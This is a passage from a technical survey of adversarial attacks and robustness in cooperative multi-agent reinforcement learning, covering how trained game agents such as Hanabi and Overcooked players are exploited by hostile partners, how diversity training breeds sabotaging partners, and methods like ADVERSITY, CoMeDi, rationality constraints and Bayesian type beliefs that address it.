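A two-player zero-sum game like Go always has a policy that guarantees the security value, which is the most any policy can get against a perfect opponent. If an attacker pushes the victim below that value, the victim's policy is at fault. In a collaborative game, the best policy with good partners usually relies on them. A car that passes oncoming traffic at speed relies on the other drivers to stay in their lanes, and a hostile driver can swerve. This vulnerability is not a training failure, because driving would be nearly impossible without that reliance.

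The damage in a collaborative game therefore has two parts, as it did in the lever game. Let $C$ be the agent's return with a cooperative partner, $A$ its return with the attacker, and $v$ its security value. Then

$$C-A=(C-v)+(v-A)$$

The first bracket is the loss that no training could prevent, and the second is what the agent could have kept. In the cat-and-dog game, Alice loses 20 points when Bob is hostile, and she could have kept 16 of them by quitting. An attack measures only the total, $C-A$. To divide it into the two parts, researchers need at least an estimate of $v$, for example from an agent trained against a hostile partner from the start.

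The reduction to a single-agent problem also works in common-payoff games. It needs a frozen victim, but the two equations don't require the players' rewards to be opposed, so an attacker can use the negative of the shared reward as its own. Neural networks presumably respond badly to unfamiliar input in these games too. If anything, the problem should be worse in agents that have met only helpful partners, since KataGo at least trained to beat an opponent.

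Attacks are less informative when a partner has an easy way to do damage. An attacker trained against a Hanabi agent, for example, would probably just misplay cards until the team ran out of lives, which would reveal nothing about the agent.

### Compromised teammates and the lost ally

It is also hard to tell why a cooperative team fails under attack. In Adversarial Minority Influence, a 2023 method, the attacker controls one member of a trained team and uses it to sway the others towards actions that suit the attacker. Peng, Zheng and colleagues (2025) argue in *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* that a team attacked this way may fail because the compromised agent misled its teammates, or simply because the team lost an ally it needed. In their experiments, making one team member act at random severely raised the failure rate, though they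 give no figures.

The objection is serious, as two small games show. In the lever game, an agent that always pulls the 0.9 lever earns 0.9 with a cooperative partner, 0.09 with one that pulls at random and 0 with a hostile one, so a random partner causes nine tenths of the loss that a hostile one does. In the cat-and-dog game, Alice gets 5 if Bob answers correctly, −5 on average if he guesses at random and −15 if he answers wrongly on purpose, so a random partner causes half the loss. In both games, comparing only the cooperative and hostile partners would make the whole loss look like the effect of the attack.

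A fair test of a compromised teammate would thus need at least the controls that Gleave and colleagues used: a teammate that acts at random and one that does nothing. Their blinding test, which hides the compromised agent from the others, would also help. If the others recover, its behaviour was misleading them; if they don't, they probably just lacked a helpful teammate. However, hiding a teammate may also make the team coordinate worse.

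A team that loses one member may still succeed if the others can learn to cover for it. *Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) builds on this observation with an attack that disrupts one agent first and then the teammates that respond. The paper reports that this does far more harm than attacking agents individually. Existing robust policies failed to defend against it.

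### Bystanders and half-blind opponents

Peng and colleagues avoided the lost-ally problem by using attackers from outside the team. These attackers were neutral bystanders that took no direct part in the victims' task and could influence them only through their shared surroundings. The attackers had no access to the victims' reward, so they learned from visible signs of failure, such as damage or delay. The researchers tested this in small battles from the strategy game StarCraft II and in a driving simulator.

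| Victims' success rate | No attack | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| StarCraft II, one soldier per side | 100% | 4% |
| StarCraft II, eight soldiers per side | 95% | 8% |
| Highway | 100% | 12% |
| Intersection | 72% | 28% |

In StarCraft II, the victims had trained among bystanders that moved at random, so random movement alone is unlikely to explain their collapse. The bystanders could still have won by blocking the victims' path, and a blinding test would have helped rule this out. The driving results are harder to interpret, for the reason Gleave and colleagues gave. Three hostile cars can hold up even the best driver, and without knowing how well the best possible driver would have done, we can't tell how much of the drop from 100% to 12% came from weaknesses in the victims' policies.

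*SUB-PLAY* (Ma, Dai and colleagues, 2024) extended the reduction to attacks by an opposing team that sees only part of the game. If the victim team's policies are frozen, the attackers face a cooperative problem of their own. Each attacker learned a separate policy for each number of victims it might see, and shared experience between these policies so that rare situations also got enough training. In chase games with the victims as hunters and the attackers as faster prey, the attacks cut the victims' performance to between 52% and 59% of its normal level, on average.

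The hunters' normal performance was measured against prey that moved at a fixed speed in a fixed direction until they hit something, so any competent prey would have looked like an attack. The trained prey mostly fled to the edge of the map at top speed and dodged, and the attack still worked when the prey couldn't see the hunters. This seems more like good evasion than exploiting one particular team. Ma and colleagues did find differences in the activity of the victims' networks, and their attackers nearly always outperformed prey from ordinary self-play. But the evidence for a specific vulnerability is much weaker than in Go, where the attackers were demonstrably bad players.

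### What retraining costs a team

Ma and colleagues found that retraining the victims against the attack was not enough to stop it, and that switching between several policies helped only moderately. Peng and colleagues measured what retraining can cost. In one StarCraft II battle, it raised the victims' success rate under attack from 0 to 80%, but lowered their success rate without an attack from 95% to 35%. If a share $q$ of games involve the attacker, retraining is better only if

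$$0.8q+0.35(1-q)>0.95(1-q)\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad q>\frac{3}{7}\approx 0.43$$

Few teams will face this attacker in more than two games out of five, and a new attacker might still defeat the retrained team. Two later approaches try to reduce the drawbacks of retraining, either by training only against partners that behave rationally or by having the agent estimate how likely its partner is to be hostile.

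Training against an attacker that adapts gives better results when the threat is a free-rider, which tries to increase its own payoff rather than make the team fail. *Learning to Contest* (2026) compared cooperative agents trained against fixed free-riders with agents trained against free-riders that kept learning. The score for how far a new free-rider could exploit the team was between 1.8 and 2.2 after training against fixed free-riders, and between about 1.2 and 1.5 after training against learning ones. Training against one learning free-rider, four of them or a league made no measurable difference. A lone free-rider was the worst case, and larger groups of free-riders gained less because more defection left less cooperation to exploit.

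## Adversarial diversity training and the problem of sabotage

In research on cooperative agents, "adversarial" often means that an algorithm searches for training partners with whom the agent does badly, and the agent then learns to do better with them. It does not mean that the finished agent will face hostile partners. Hostile partners still appear during training, because the easiest way for a partner to produce a low score is to sabotage the game. Much of the work on these methods has gone into preventing this.

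### Incompatibility as a measure of difference

Training with varied partners helps only if they differ in ways that matter, and comparing their actions is a poor test of that. *Adversarial Diversity in Hanabi* (Cui, Lupu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a walking robot that wiggles a finger at some point. Comparing actions would count each choice of moment as a new policy, although the gait never changes. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh, 2023) describes two pairs of cooks who divide the work in the same way but take different routes around the kitchen.

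Swapping partners is a better test. If a cook from one pair works equally well with a cook from the other, the difference between the pairs is irrelevant. If the mixed pair fails, the two pairs probably follow different conventions. Adversarial diversity turns this test into a training objective. Given an existing policy $\mu$, it trains a new policy $\pi$ to maximise

$$(1-\lambda)\,J(\pi,\pi)-\lambda\,J(\pi,\mu)$$

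The first term is the return in self-play, and the second is the return with the existing policy $\mu$, which counts against $\pi$ with a weight set by $\lambda$. Charakorn and colleagues proposed a method of this kind, called LIPO, in 2023. Cui and colleagues used a simpler version as their baseline, with $\lambda=1/4$. In three quarters of its training games, $\pi$ plays with itself for the normal reward. In the rest, it plays with $\mu$ and the reward is reversed. Cui and colleagues call $\pi$ the adversary, although they want it to be a skilled and reasonable teammate.

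Sarkar and colleagues give a more formal reason for the objective. Suppose we have a pool $D$ of conventions and want it to contain a good match for whichever partner turns up. Adding $\pi$ improves the expected return of the best match by at least

$$p(\pi)\left[J(\pi,\pi)-\max_{\mu\in D}J(\pi,\mu)\right]$$

where $p(\pi)$ is the probability of meeting a partner that plays like $\pi$. The bracket is large when $\pi$ does well with itself and badly with everything already in the pool. Training maximises the bracket and ignores $p(\pi)$, which nobody knows in advance. A policy can therefore score very well in training even if no real partner would ever play like it.

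### Handshakes

The objective rewards a policy for failing with $\mu$, whatever the cause. The policy can find a different convention, or it can keep the same convention and sabotage the game whenever it detects an unfamiliar partner. Sabotage is deliberately bad play that lowers the shared reward.

The policy can tell the two kinds of partner apart with what Sarkar and colleagues call a handshake. In their cooking example, one chef starts by putting a plate in an odd place. A partner from the same training run picks it up. If the plate is still there a moment later, the partner is not from that run, and the chef sabotages the game for the rest of the episode. Two such policies may cook in exactly the same way after a successful handshake and so add no variety to the pool.

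A short calculation shows how strong the incentive is. Suppose $\pi$ plays the same convention as $\mu$, so it earns $R$ with either partner and its objective is $(1-2\lambda)R$. Now add a handshake that costs $c$ in self-play and reduces the return with $\mu$ to 0. The objective becomes $(1-\lambda)(R-c)$, which is higher if

$$c<\frac{\lambda}{1-\lambda}R$$

With $\lambda=1/4$, the handshake is worthwhile even if it reduces the self-play return by up to a third. In practice it reduces the return very little, because successful self-play visits only a small share of the possible situations, and a policy can take any action in the others without lowering its self-play score.

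The Hanabi baseline agents behaved as this argument predicts. They scored about 23.9 in self-play, but practically 0 with the policy they had trained to differ from and close to 0 with almost everyone else. Cui and colleagues counted how often an agent played a card that the hints had already shown to be unplayable. The baseline agents did this 1.57 times per game even with partners they had not trained with. They also caused 2.67 of the team's three lost lives on average, so they were ending games on purpose.

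### ADVERSITY

The method that Cui and colleagues proposed, ADVERSITY, stops the agent from finding out which kind of partner it has. It builds on off-belief learning, in which an agent interprets the past as if some fixed policy had chosen every earlier move. Training plays out a real game, but takes its rewards from short imagined continuations. At each turn, it does the following:

1. Choose an imagined partner. With probability $\lambda$ it is the existing policy $\mu$, and otherwise it is a copy of the new policy $\pi$.
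2. Reinterpret the past. Draw a set of hidden cards that fits what the player has seen, on the supposition that $\mu$ made every earlier move. If the imagined partner is a copy of $\pi$, suppose instead that an earlier version of $\pi$ made them.
3. Apply the player's chosen action to the imagined game, let the imagined partner reply, and record both rewards, $r_t$ and $r_{t+1}$.
4. Reverse the sign of both rewards if the partner was $\mu$.

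The agent learns to predict, and then to maximise,

$$w\,(r_t+\gamma r_{t+1})+\gamma^2 V$$

where $w$ is $-1$ if the partner was $\mu$ and $1$ otherwise, and $V$ is the estimated value of the situation that follows. The real game continues undisturbed, and the next turn brings a new draw.

A handshake is useless here because the history of the game contains no information about who the next imagined partner will be. Suppose the agent could play a card that would lose the team $x$ points with any partner. Playing it lowers the agent's objective by $x$ with probability $1-\lambda$ and raises it by $x$ with probability $\lambda$, so the average change is $-(1-2\lambda)x$. With $\lambda=1/4$, the agent loses half a point for every point of damage, so it has no reason to play the card. The objective still rewards sending a hint that $\mu$ would misread, because the hint does damage only when the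 partner is $\mu$.

Reinterpreting the past also keeps the comparison fair. If $\pi$ had made all the earlier moves, $\mu$ might play badly only because the resulting situation never occurred in its training. The imagined history makes it more likely that the situation is familiar to $\mu$.

The method must still prevent the new policy from developing private conventions with itself, so Cui and colleagues train it in seven levels, starting from grounded beliefs and building each level on the one below, as in off-belief learning. The value of $\lambda$ starts at 0.25 and falls by 0.08 per level until it reaches 0. The top levels are therefore no longer trained to be incompatible with $\mu$, but they inherit an incompatible style of play from the levels below.

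Cui and colleagues ran the baseline and ADVERSITY three times each against four existing policies. Rank Bot is an Other-Play agent that prefers rank hints, Color Bot prefers colour hints, Clone Bot imitates human players, and the fourth is an off-belief agent. The table gives the average Hanabi score when agents from separate runs play together, and the average number of cards per game that an agent plays with the existing policy even though they are known to be unplayable.

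| Existing policy | Score between runs, baseline | Score between runs, ADVERSITY | Sabotages, baseline | Sabotages, ADVERSITY |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank Bot | 0.64 | 24.09 | 2.36 | 0.06 |
| Color Bot | 1.36 | 10.93 | 1.14 | 0.10 |
| Clone Bot | 6.22 | 21.38 | 2.17 | 0.05 |
| Off-belief agent | 3.39 | 8.33 | 2.04 | 0.09 |

An ordinary off-belief agent makes about 0.06 such plays per game in self-play, through mistakes and risky bets, so the ADVERSITY figures are close to what honest play produces. The baseline figure for Color Bot is low partly because a colour hint rarely proves that a card is unplayable. Those agents played cards that nobody had hinted, and the strict definition does not count those plays.

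The best evidence that the new agents are genuinely varied is how they scored with third parties. One ADVERSITY agent, trained to be incompatible with Rank Bot, scored 2.21 with Rank Bot but 19.84 with Color Bot and 20.57 with the off-belief agent. It had learned to use colour hints to point out playable cards, a real convention that some other agents share. The corresponding baseline agent scored 0.00, 1.09 and 0.52 with the same three partners.

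ADVERSITY was less reliable against the off-belief agent. In one of the three runs, the supposedly incompatible policy scored 20.00 with it, so the training had hardly made it different. The policies from the other two runs scored 1.67 and 5.53. Agents trained against Color Bot also varied a lot from run to run. The method requires games in which players take turns and see each other's actions, and it uses so much computing that it is hard to produce many partners.

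Cui and colleagues call adapting to saboteurs a "non-goal" because sabotage is bad play, not a different way of playing well. This is reasonable because they wanted a set of test partners for measuring coordination. A score earned with a partner that plays unplayable cards would reveal very little about the agent's ability to coordinate.

### Mixed-play

ADVERSITY reinterprets hidden information, so it has nothing to work with in games where the players can see everything. Sarkar and colleagues designed CoMeDi for such games. It adds a third kind of training episode, called mixed-play. For a random number of steps, the moves come from a mixture of self-play and cross-play. The episode then switches to self-play without warning, and only this second part counts. The new policy maximises

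$$J(\pi,\pi)-\alpha J(\pi,\mu)+\beta J_M(\pi,\mu)$$

where $J_M$ is the return from the second part of mixed-play, $\mu$ is now the most compatible policy already in the pool, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are weights. A chef that finds its plate untouched can no longer be sure that it should ruin the game. It may be in a mixed-play episode, in which good cooking from this point on earns a positive reward.

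The researchers tested the effect of $\beta$ in Balance Beam, a game in which two players stand on a line of five positions and must move at every step. Landing on the same position earns a high reward, while stepping off the line ends the game and incurs a large penalty. When the new policy was trained without mixed-play and paired with the earlier policy, a player stepped off in 16% of games. This never happened with any of the three positive weights they tried. At $\beta=0.5$, the new policy scored a perfect 2.0 in self-play and only 0.2 with the earlier policy. At $\beta=1$, however, it coordinated perfectly with the earlier policy in 24% of games, so too much mixed-play removes some of the difference the method is meant to create.

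Removing the saboteurs also produced better training partners. In a study with 25 people, an agent trained on CoMeDi's partners averaged 3.68 in an Overcooked kitchen, compared with 2.48 for an agent trained on partners made without mixed-play and 3.25 for an expert human partner.

### Sabotage without recognition

ADVERSITY and CoMeDi both assume that an agent sabotages because it can tell who its partner is. In *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*, Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025) show that sabotage can also occur when agents have nothing to observe. Their example is a common-payoff game with a single move. One player picks a row of a payoff matrix, the other picks a column, and both receive the number in that cell.

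| | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| **B** | 0 | −1 | 1 |

We want two teams with different conventions. The natural choice is for the first team to play A and C and the second to play B and E, so that each team earns 1 on its own and mixed teams earn 0. But the first team's column player can do better on the adversarial objective by switching from C to D. This lowers its own team's payoff by 0.1, but a stranger who plays B now gets $-1$ instead of 0. With $\lambda=1/4$, C is worth $0.75\times1-0.25\times0=0.75$ and D is worth $0.75\times0.9+0.25\times1=0.925$.

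Action D is never sensible in the original game, because C gives a higher payoff whichever row the partner picks. The player still chooses D without knowing who its partner is, so concealing the partner's identity cannot prevent the sabotage. The earlier calculation for an unplayable Hanabi card assumed that the card hurts every team equally, but D hurts the stranger ten times as much as it hurts the player's own team. With $\lambda=1/4$, sabotage is worthwhile whenever that ratio exceeds 3.

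Lauffer and colleagues found the same problem in larger games. In STORM, two players walk around a grid collecting red and green coins, and earn a reward when they meet and show coins of the same colour. They added a square that reduces both players' reward by 0.1 for every step either spends on it. A CoMeDi agent learned to go there when it played with a stranger. In a small Overcooked kitchen called Cramped Room, CoMeDi agents blocked the plate dispenser so that their partner could not serve anything. Mixed-play reduces sabotage in some games, and the study with people suggests that this reduction is useful, but mixed-play does not remove the incentive to sabotage.

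### Requiring a rational partner

Lauffer and colleagues propose restricting which partners the search may produce. Let $O$ be any adversarial objective, such as a low score for the agent. Their rationality-preserving policy optimisation searches for

$$\max_{\pi}\;O(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \pi\in BR(\pi')\ \text{for some policy }\pi'$$

where $BR(\pi')$ is the set of best responses to $\pi'$. In words, the partner may be as awkward as it likes for this particular agent, provided that there is someone with whom its behaviour would be the best possible. In the matrix above, C is the best response to A and E is the best response to B, but D is not a best response to anything. The constraint rules it out and leaves the two natural teams.

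The same rule makes adversarial training useful in cooperative games. In a version of another of their examples, two players each choose a side, and the partner has a third option of wrecking the game.

| Shared payoff | Partner goes left | Partner goes right | Partner wrecks |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent goes left** | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| **Agent goes right** | 0 | 1 | −1 |

An unrestricted adversary always wrecks the game. The agent gets −1 whatever it does, so it has nothing to learn. Wrecking is never a best response, so a rational adversary has to go left or right. If the agent always goes left, the adversary goes right, which would be the correct choice with an agent that goes right. The agent can respond by going right more often. The process settles when the agent chooses each side half the time and averages 0.5 with any rational partner.

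#### Manipulators

Directly checking whether a neural network is a best response to some possible policy would be very hard. Rational policy gradient, the paper's training algorithm, avoids this check by adding another agent, the manipulator. The partner trains only to maximize its reward in a separate copy of the game, where its teammate is the manipulator. The manipulator has the adversarial objective and can pursue it only by influencing what the partner learns, which it does through opponent shaping, the technique behind LOLA.

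Let $\theta$ be the partner's parameters, $\theta^M$ the manipulator's, and $U$ the partner's own return. Each update has two stages. First, the algorithm makes a trial copy of the partner and trains it for one or more steps with the manipulator:

$$\theta'=\theta+\alpha_1\nabla_{\theta}U(\theta,\theta^M)$$

Then it lets this trial copy play with the agent under attack and measures the adversarial objective. It adjusts the manipulator according to how the manipulator's behaviour affected that result:

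$$\theta^M\leftarrow\theta^M+\alpha_2\nabla_{\theta^M}O(\theta')$$

Finally, the real partner takes an ordinary learning step with the manipulator, and the cycle repeats. After training, the researchers throw the manipulator away.

In the game with two sides, the manipulator can go right in its own copy of the game, which teaches the partner to go right. The partner then collides with an agent that goes left. Nothing the manipulator does could make sabotage the partner's best choice, so the partner never learns to sabotage the game.

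Partners trained this way could still fail because they had only played with manipulators. The algorithm therefore includes a small share of games with the policies they will later face. If this share is too large, the manipulator loses its influence. Adding manipulators also made adversarial diversity training about three times slower in the experiments, and Lauffer and colleagues have no proof that the partners always end up rational.

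#### Results in Overcooked

The table shows the scores of three diversity methods in Cramped Room.

| Method | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial diversity | 240 | 1.25 |
| CoMeDi | 220 | 2 |
| Adversarial diversity with the rationality constraint | 240 | 240 |

Videos of the games show that the scores of 1.25 and 2 came from agents blocking the plates. Those scores are therefore failures and the 240 is a success, even though all three methods were looking for teams that fail together. Once the agents had to be rational, no incompatibility remained. Lauffer and colleagues conclude that this kitchen has very little room for different conventions.

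In the same kitchen, they also attacked a fixed agent that had trained by self-play. That agent scored 240 with itself and 4.6 with a rational adversary. It expected both players to move around each other clockwise, but the adversary moved counterclockwise, so each waited for the other to move. The two results are consistent if incompatibility depends on how rigid the players are as well as on their conventions. A partner's walking counterclockwise has little effect on an agent that can adjust, but it severely hurts the score of one that can't. This attack is more informative than blocking the plates because it exposes a weakness that training could fix and that a well-meaning stranger might also trigger.

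Agents trained with the constraint did adjust. In STORM, two agents with different conventions first collected coins of opposite colours, then responded to the mismatch by collecting matching ones, which earned them part of the reward. In an Overcooked kitchen where one player has to hand ingredients to the other, a constrained agent in the receiving role did almost perfectly with partners from every method in the comparison. Self-play agents often scored close to 0 with partners from other methods.

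### Other ways to keep saboteurs out

Three further methods from 2025 deal with sabotage by limiting where the training partners come from or how the algorithm chooses them.

*Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models* (Chaudhary, Liang and colleagues, 2025) trains a generative model on the play of cooperative agents, then freezes it. An adversary searches the model's inputs for partners that the agent handles badly, but it cannot change the model, which has learned only from cooperative play. The adversary maximises regret, the gap between what the partner earns with a copy of itself and what it earns with the agent. When the adversary minimised the score instead, the search mostly returned to one region of the model, where one partner stood still in a corner. In tests with 40 people, the regret method scored 38% higher than the previous best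 in a complex Overcooked kitchen, and about the same in an easier one.

*ROTATE* (Wang, Nativi and colleagues, 2025) uses a small game to show that regret alone would not have been enough. The partner chooses between X, which gives the team 5 whatever the agent does, and Y, which gives the team 1 or 0 depending on the agent's response. The agent picks the better response to Y with probability $p$. The agent's regret is 0 with X and $1-p$ with Y, so a partner that maximises regret chooses Y, even though X gives the team a higher payoff.

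ROTATE alternates between training an agent and training new partners to maximise its regret. It adds a bonus for how well the partner could do with its own best response. If only the start of the game counts, with a bonus of weight $\lambda$, the partner's return with its best response is at least

$$\frac{\lambda R_{\max}+R_{\min}}{\lambda+1}$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the highest return any team can reach and $R_{\min}$ is the lowest return any partner can inflict on the current agent. A larger bonus pushes the guarantee towards $R_{\max}$.

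This guarantee still allows handshakes, because a partner can play well with its best response and badly in every situation that only a stranger would reach. ROTATE therefore measures regret and applies the bonus in all the situations that come up during training, including those the agent itself creates. Wang and colleagues tested this in a five-round version of the game with two sides, in which either player could wreck the game and end it at once. A partner trained on regret measured from the start of the game wrecked it in more than a third of the possible situations, while ROTATE's partner almost never did.

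In ROTATE, a partner should remain able to succeed with some teammate from the situations it reaches in training, but it need not be a best response to any teammate. Lauffer and colleagues instead require the partner to be a best response to some teammate, but allow it to behave badly in situations that teammate would never reach.

In *Unsupervised Partner Design Enables Robust Ad-hoc Teamwork*, Ruhdorfer, Bortoletto and colleagues (2025) make partners without training an adversary, by mixing the agent's own policy with biased random behaviour. They choose the partners with the most variable results, which they take as a sign that the agent can learn from them. A partner that ruined every game would presumably produce the same low score each time, so it would not be chosen either.

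### What training without saboteurs leaves out

All these methods make training useful by excluding partners whose goal is to make the team fail. Wang and colleagues explicitly assume that the partners an agent will eventually meet act in good faith. The usual definition of ad hoc teamwork also rules out conflicting goals, and recent papers such as *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)* (2025) and *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (2026) follow it. Training can therefore make an agent robust to a very wide range of unfamiliar partners without improving its robustness to hostile ones.

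Lauffer and colleagues show the difference in a version of STORM where players cannot see each other. They trained agents in seven ways and then attacked each one. A rational attacker must satisfy the paper's constraint, while an unrestricted attacker may do anything. The last column shows results for a rational attacker that maximises regret, which is measured against another agent that trains alongside it.

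| How the agent was trained | Unrestricted attacker | Rational attacker | Rational attacker, regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 0 | 0.96 | 0.16 |
| Adversarial training | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Adversarial training, constrained | 0 | 0.88 | 0.72 |
| Regret training | 0 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| Regret training, constrained | 0 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Adversarial diversity | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Adversarial diversity, constrained | 0 | 0.96 | 0.25 |

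The constrained methods clearly help against rational attackers, especially the one that maximises regret. But every agent scores 0 against the unrestricted attacker, including those with the best results elsewhere.

These zeros are unavoidable because the unrestricted attacker collects no coins, so the agent has nothing to match and cannot earn a reward. The security value of the game is therefore 0. Agents trained without the constraint also did worse with rational attackers than their constrained counterparts. Those from plain adversarial training and plain adversarial diversity earned nothing in training and scored 0 with rational attackers. The agent from plain regret training earned 0.13 in training and 0.42 to 0.50 with rational attackers, compared with about 0.85 for the constrained version. In games like this one, leaving saboteurs out of training has no downside and makes learning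 easier.

The exclusion is more costly when the agent could protect itself. Suppose the agent can follow a joint plan or work mostly alone, and both players receive these payoffs:

| Shared payoff | Partner helps | Partner obstructs |
|---|---|---|
| **Joint plan** | 4 | 0 |
| **Solo plan** | 3 | 2 |

Obstructing lowers the shared payoff whatever the agent does, so it is never a best response. An agent trained only with rational partners will therefore never encounter obstruction and will always choose the joint plan. With a hostile partner, the agent then gets 0, although the solo plan would have guaranteed 2. Like the safe action in the earlier example, the solo plan is better when a hostile partner is likely enough, which here means a probability above 1/3. Unrestricted adversarial training would have found the solo plan in this game, because the agent can still get a positive payoff with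 a saboteur and so has a reason to change its behaviour.

A small change to the payoffs reverses the result. If the solo plan yielded 3 in both columns, a partner facing an agent that works alone would get 3 whether it helped or obstructed. Obstructing would then tie for best response, the constraint would allow it, and the agent could learn to be careful. Whether training prepares an agent for obstruction thus depends on whether a partner can ever obstruct without lowering its own payoff, which has little to do with how likely the agent is to meet a hostile partner.

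The constraint does admit partners that harm the agent for their own benefit. Lauffer and colleagues also tried Chicken, where a partner that refuses to swerve gains 1 if the agent swerves. Refusing is a best response to an agent that swerves, so adversarial training produced the same result with or without the constraint. The adversary never swerved, and the agent learned to swerve every time. Swerving avoids a crash, in which both players would lose 10, but it also makes the agent easy to exploit, as in the bargaining games.

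ROTATE's experiments give some evidence that an agent's ability to manage alone matters in practice. One comparison method, Minimax Return, trains the agent against partners whose only aim is to lower its score. ROTATE did best in five of the six cooperative tasks, but Minimax Return won in the sixth, an Overcooked kitchen where each player's side has everything needed to cook. Minimax Return did worst in the two tasks where a team can't score without coordinating. These results show that training against saboteurs need not ruin an agent's ability to cooperate if the agent can still achieve something without its partner's help. They don't measure protection against an attack, because the test partners were all competent and none was hostile.

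## Training for partners who may be hostile

Minimax Return is a form of worst-case training, the most direct way to prepare an agent for a hostile partner. It seeks the policy that does best when paired with its most damaging partner, so an exact solution would guarantee the agent at least its security value. In a larger team, the loyal members take the agent's role, and any members an attacker controls take the partner's.

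The usual objection to worst-case training is that it makes an agent too cautious with well-meaning partners. In the game with a joint plan and a solo plan, the agent learns the solo plan, which guarantees 2 but earns only 3 with a helpful partner, where the joint plan would earn 4. In teams the caution can be extreme. M3DDPG, an early method, trains each agent as if all its teammates were working against it. In *Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2023) call this overly conservative because an attacker is unlikely to control everyone.

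### What caution costs

*A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork* (Villin, Kleine Buening and Dimitrakakis, 2025) compares three training objectives in a three-round prisoner's dilemma. In each round, both players got 4 points if they cooperated and 1 if they defected, while a lone defector got 5 and its partner 0. The agents trained with copies of themselves and with nine fixed strategies, such as always defecting and tit-for-tat. One agent was trained to maximise its average return, another to maximise its return with the worst partner, and a third to minimise its largest regret, which is the gap between its return and the best possible return with the same partner.

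| Training goal | Average return | Return with worst partner | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best average | 8.54 | 2.00 | 4.97 |
| Best worst case | 7.69 | 3.00 | 9.00 |
| Smallest regret | 8.23 | 2.26 | 3.79 |

Caution lowered the average score by 0.85 points and raised the score with the worst partner by 1 point. If a share $q$ of partners are of the worst kind and the rest resemble the training mixture, caution raises the expected score only when $q$ exceeds about 0.46.

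The cautious agent mostly defected. Two copies that always defect earn 3 each instead of a possible 12, which probably explains the regret of 9. Its training had concentrated on a partner that always defects, so it had hardly any experience of cooperation and never learned to respond to it.

Caution does not always lower the average score, though. With 512 new strategies that resembled the original nine, the cautious agent averaged 8.34, slightly more than the 8.07 of the agent trained for the best average. In a cooking game with unfamiliar partners, it averaged 195.7 against 151.4, and it also did better with the worst partner. However, Villin and colleagues assume that partners at least partly share the agent's aims, so the worst partner in the cooking game was hard to work with but was not trying to make the agent fail.

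They also prove that a weaker guarantee holds for partners close to those in training. If a new partner's action probabilities differ from a training partner's by less than $\varepsilon$ in total, the guaranteed return over $T$ rounds falls by at most $\varepsilon T^2 r/2$, where $r$ is the largest reward in a round. In the prisoner's dilemma test, $\varepsilon=0.5$, $T=3$ and $r=5$, so the guaranteed return could fall by up to 11.25. The original guarantee was only 3, so the theorem gave no useful bound here, even though the measured worst case stayed at 3.00.

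### Beliefs about hidden types

Worst-case training ignores how likely a partner is to be hostile. The Bayesian alternative gives each teammate a hidden type and lets the agent work out the type from behaviour. Li and colleagues apply it to Byzantine failures, in which a member of a system may do anything at all and the others don't know which member it is. Their game works as follows:

1. At the start of an episode, nature draws a type $\theta^i$ for each agent, 0 for cooperative or 1 for adversarial. The types then stay fixed, and at most one agent is adversarial.
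2. At each step, every agent chooses an action from its own history $H$. The attacker replaces the action of the adversarial agent with one of its own.
3. The actions actually taken determine the next state and the shared reward.

Each agent keeps a belief $b=p(\theta\mid H)$ about the types and updates it by Bayes' rule. In equilibrium, the cooperative policies satisfy

$$\pi_*(\cdot\mid H,b)\in\arg\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim p(\theta\mid H)}\left[\min_{\hat\pi}V_\theta(s)\right]$$

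where $V_\theta(s)$ is the team's expected return from state $s$ under types $\theta$, and $\hat\pi$ is the adversary's policy. In words, an adversary of each type does its worst, and the loyal agents do as well as they can on average given what they now believe. Li and colleagues call this an *ex interim* equilibrium. The *ex ante* version, which they attribute to earlier methods, uses the prior $p(\theta)$ throughout and never updates it.

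Suppose the game with the joint plan and the solo plan repeats. A cooperative partner helps in 95% of rounds and obstructs by mistake in the rest. A hostile partner helps in 20% of rounds to look innocent. The agent starts with a 10% belief that its partner is hostile, and then the partner obstructs. The belief rises to

$$\frac{0.1\times0.8}{0.1\times0.8+0.9\times0.05}=0.64$$

For the next round alone, the joint plan is better only if the partner will help with probability above 2/3, which here requires a belief in hostility below about 0.38. The agent therefore switches to the solo plan. If the partner now helps, the belief falls to

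$$\frac{0.64\times0.2}{0.64\times0.2+0.36\times0.95}\approx0.27$$

and the agent returns to the joint plan. An agent that never updated its 10% prior would choose the joint plan however often its partner obstructed.

Li and colleagues prove that, in the long run, an agent that updates its beliefs about its teammates' types does at least as well against a worst-case adversary as one that doesn't, if the prior gives every type some probability. In practice, a neural network estimates these beliefs, because a deployed agent can't see its teammates' policies. In a small matrix game, a foraging game and a StarCraft II battle, their agents did about as well under attack as agents that knew the true types, and cooperated as well as ordinary agents when there was no attack. In StarCraft II, a traitor could fool agents without beliefs by advancing as if to help, so that two damaged soldiers fell back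 and left a weaker one exposed.

### BATPAL

An adversary may be trying to minimise the team's reward, pursuing some other goal, or malfunctioning. In *Bayesian Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Against Unknown Adversaries*, Kazari and Dán (2026) therefore allow a continuum of adversary types from 0 to 1. Type 0 maximises the team's reward, type 1 minimises it, and the types in between have other reward functions.

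Nobody can train against infinitely many types, and teammates cannot see an adversary's private reward. Their method, BATPAL, groups adversaries by how much damage they do to a reference team that trained without any adversary. Let $V_{\max}$ be the reference team's normal return, $V_{\min}$ its return when the worst possible adversary controls a given member, and $V_\rho$ its return when adversary $\rho$ controls that member. The severity of $\rho$ is

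$$\eta_\rho=\frac{V_{\max}-V_\rho}{V_{\max}-V_{\min}}$$

In one StarCraft II battle, $V_{\max}$ was 16 and $V_{\min}$ was 10, so an adversary that lowers the return to 13 has severity 0.5. This puts it in the second of four groups of equal width.

Training then repeats these steps:
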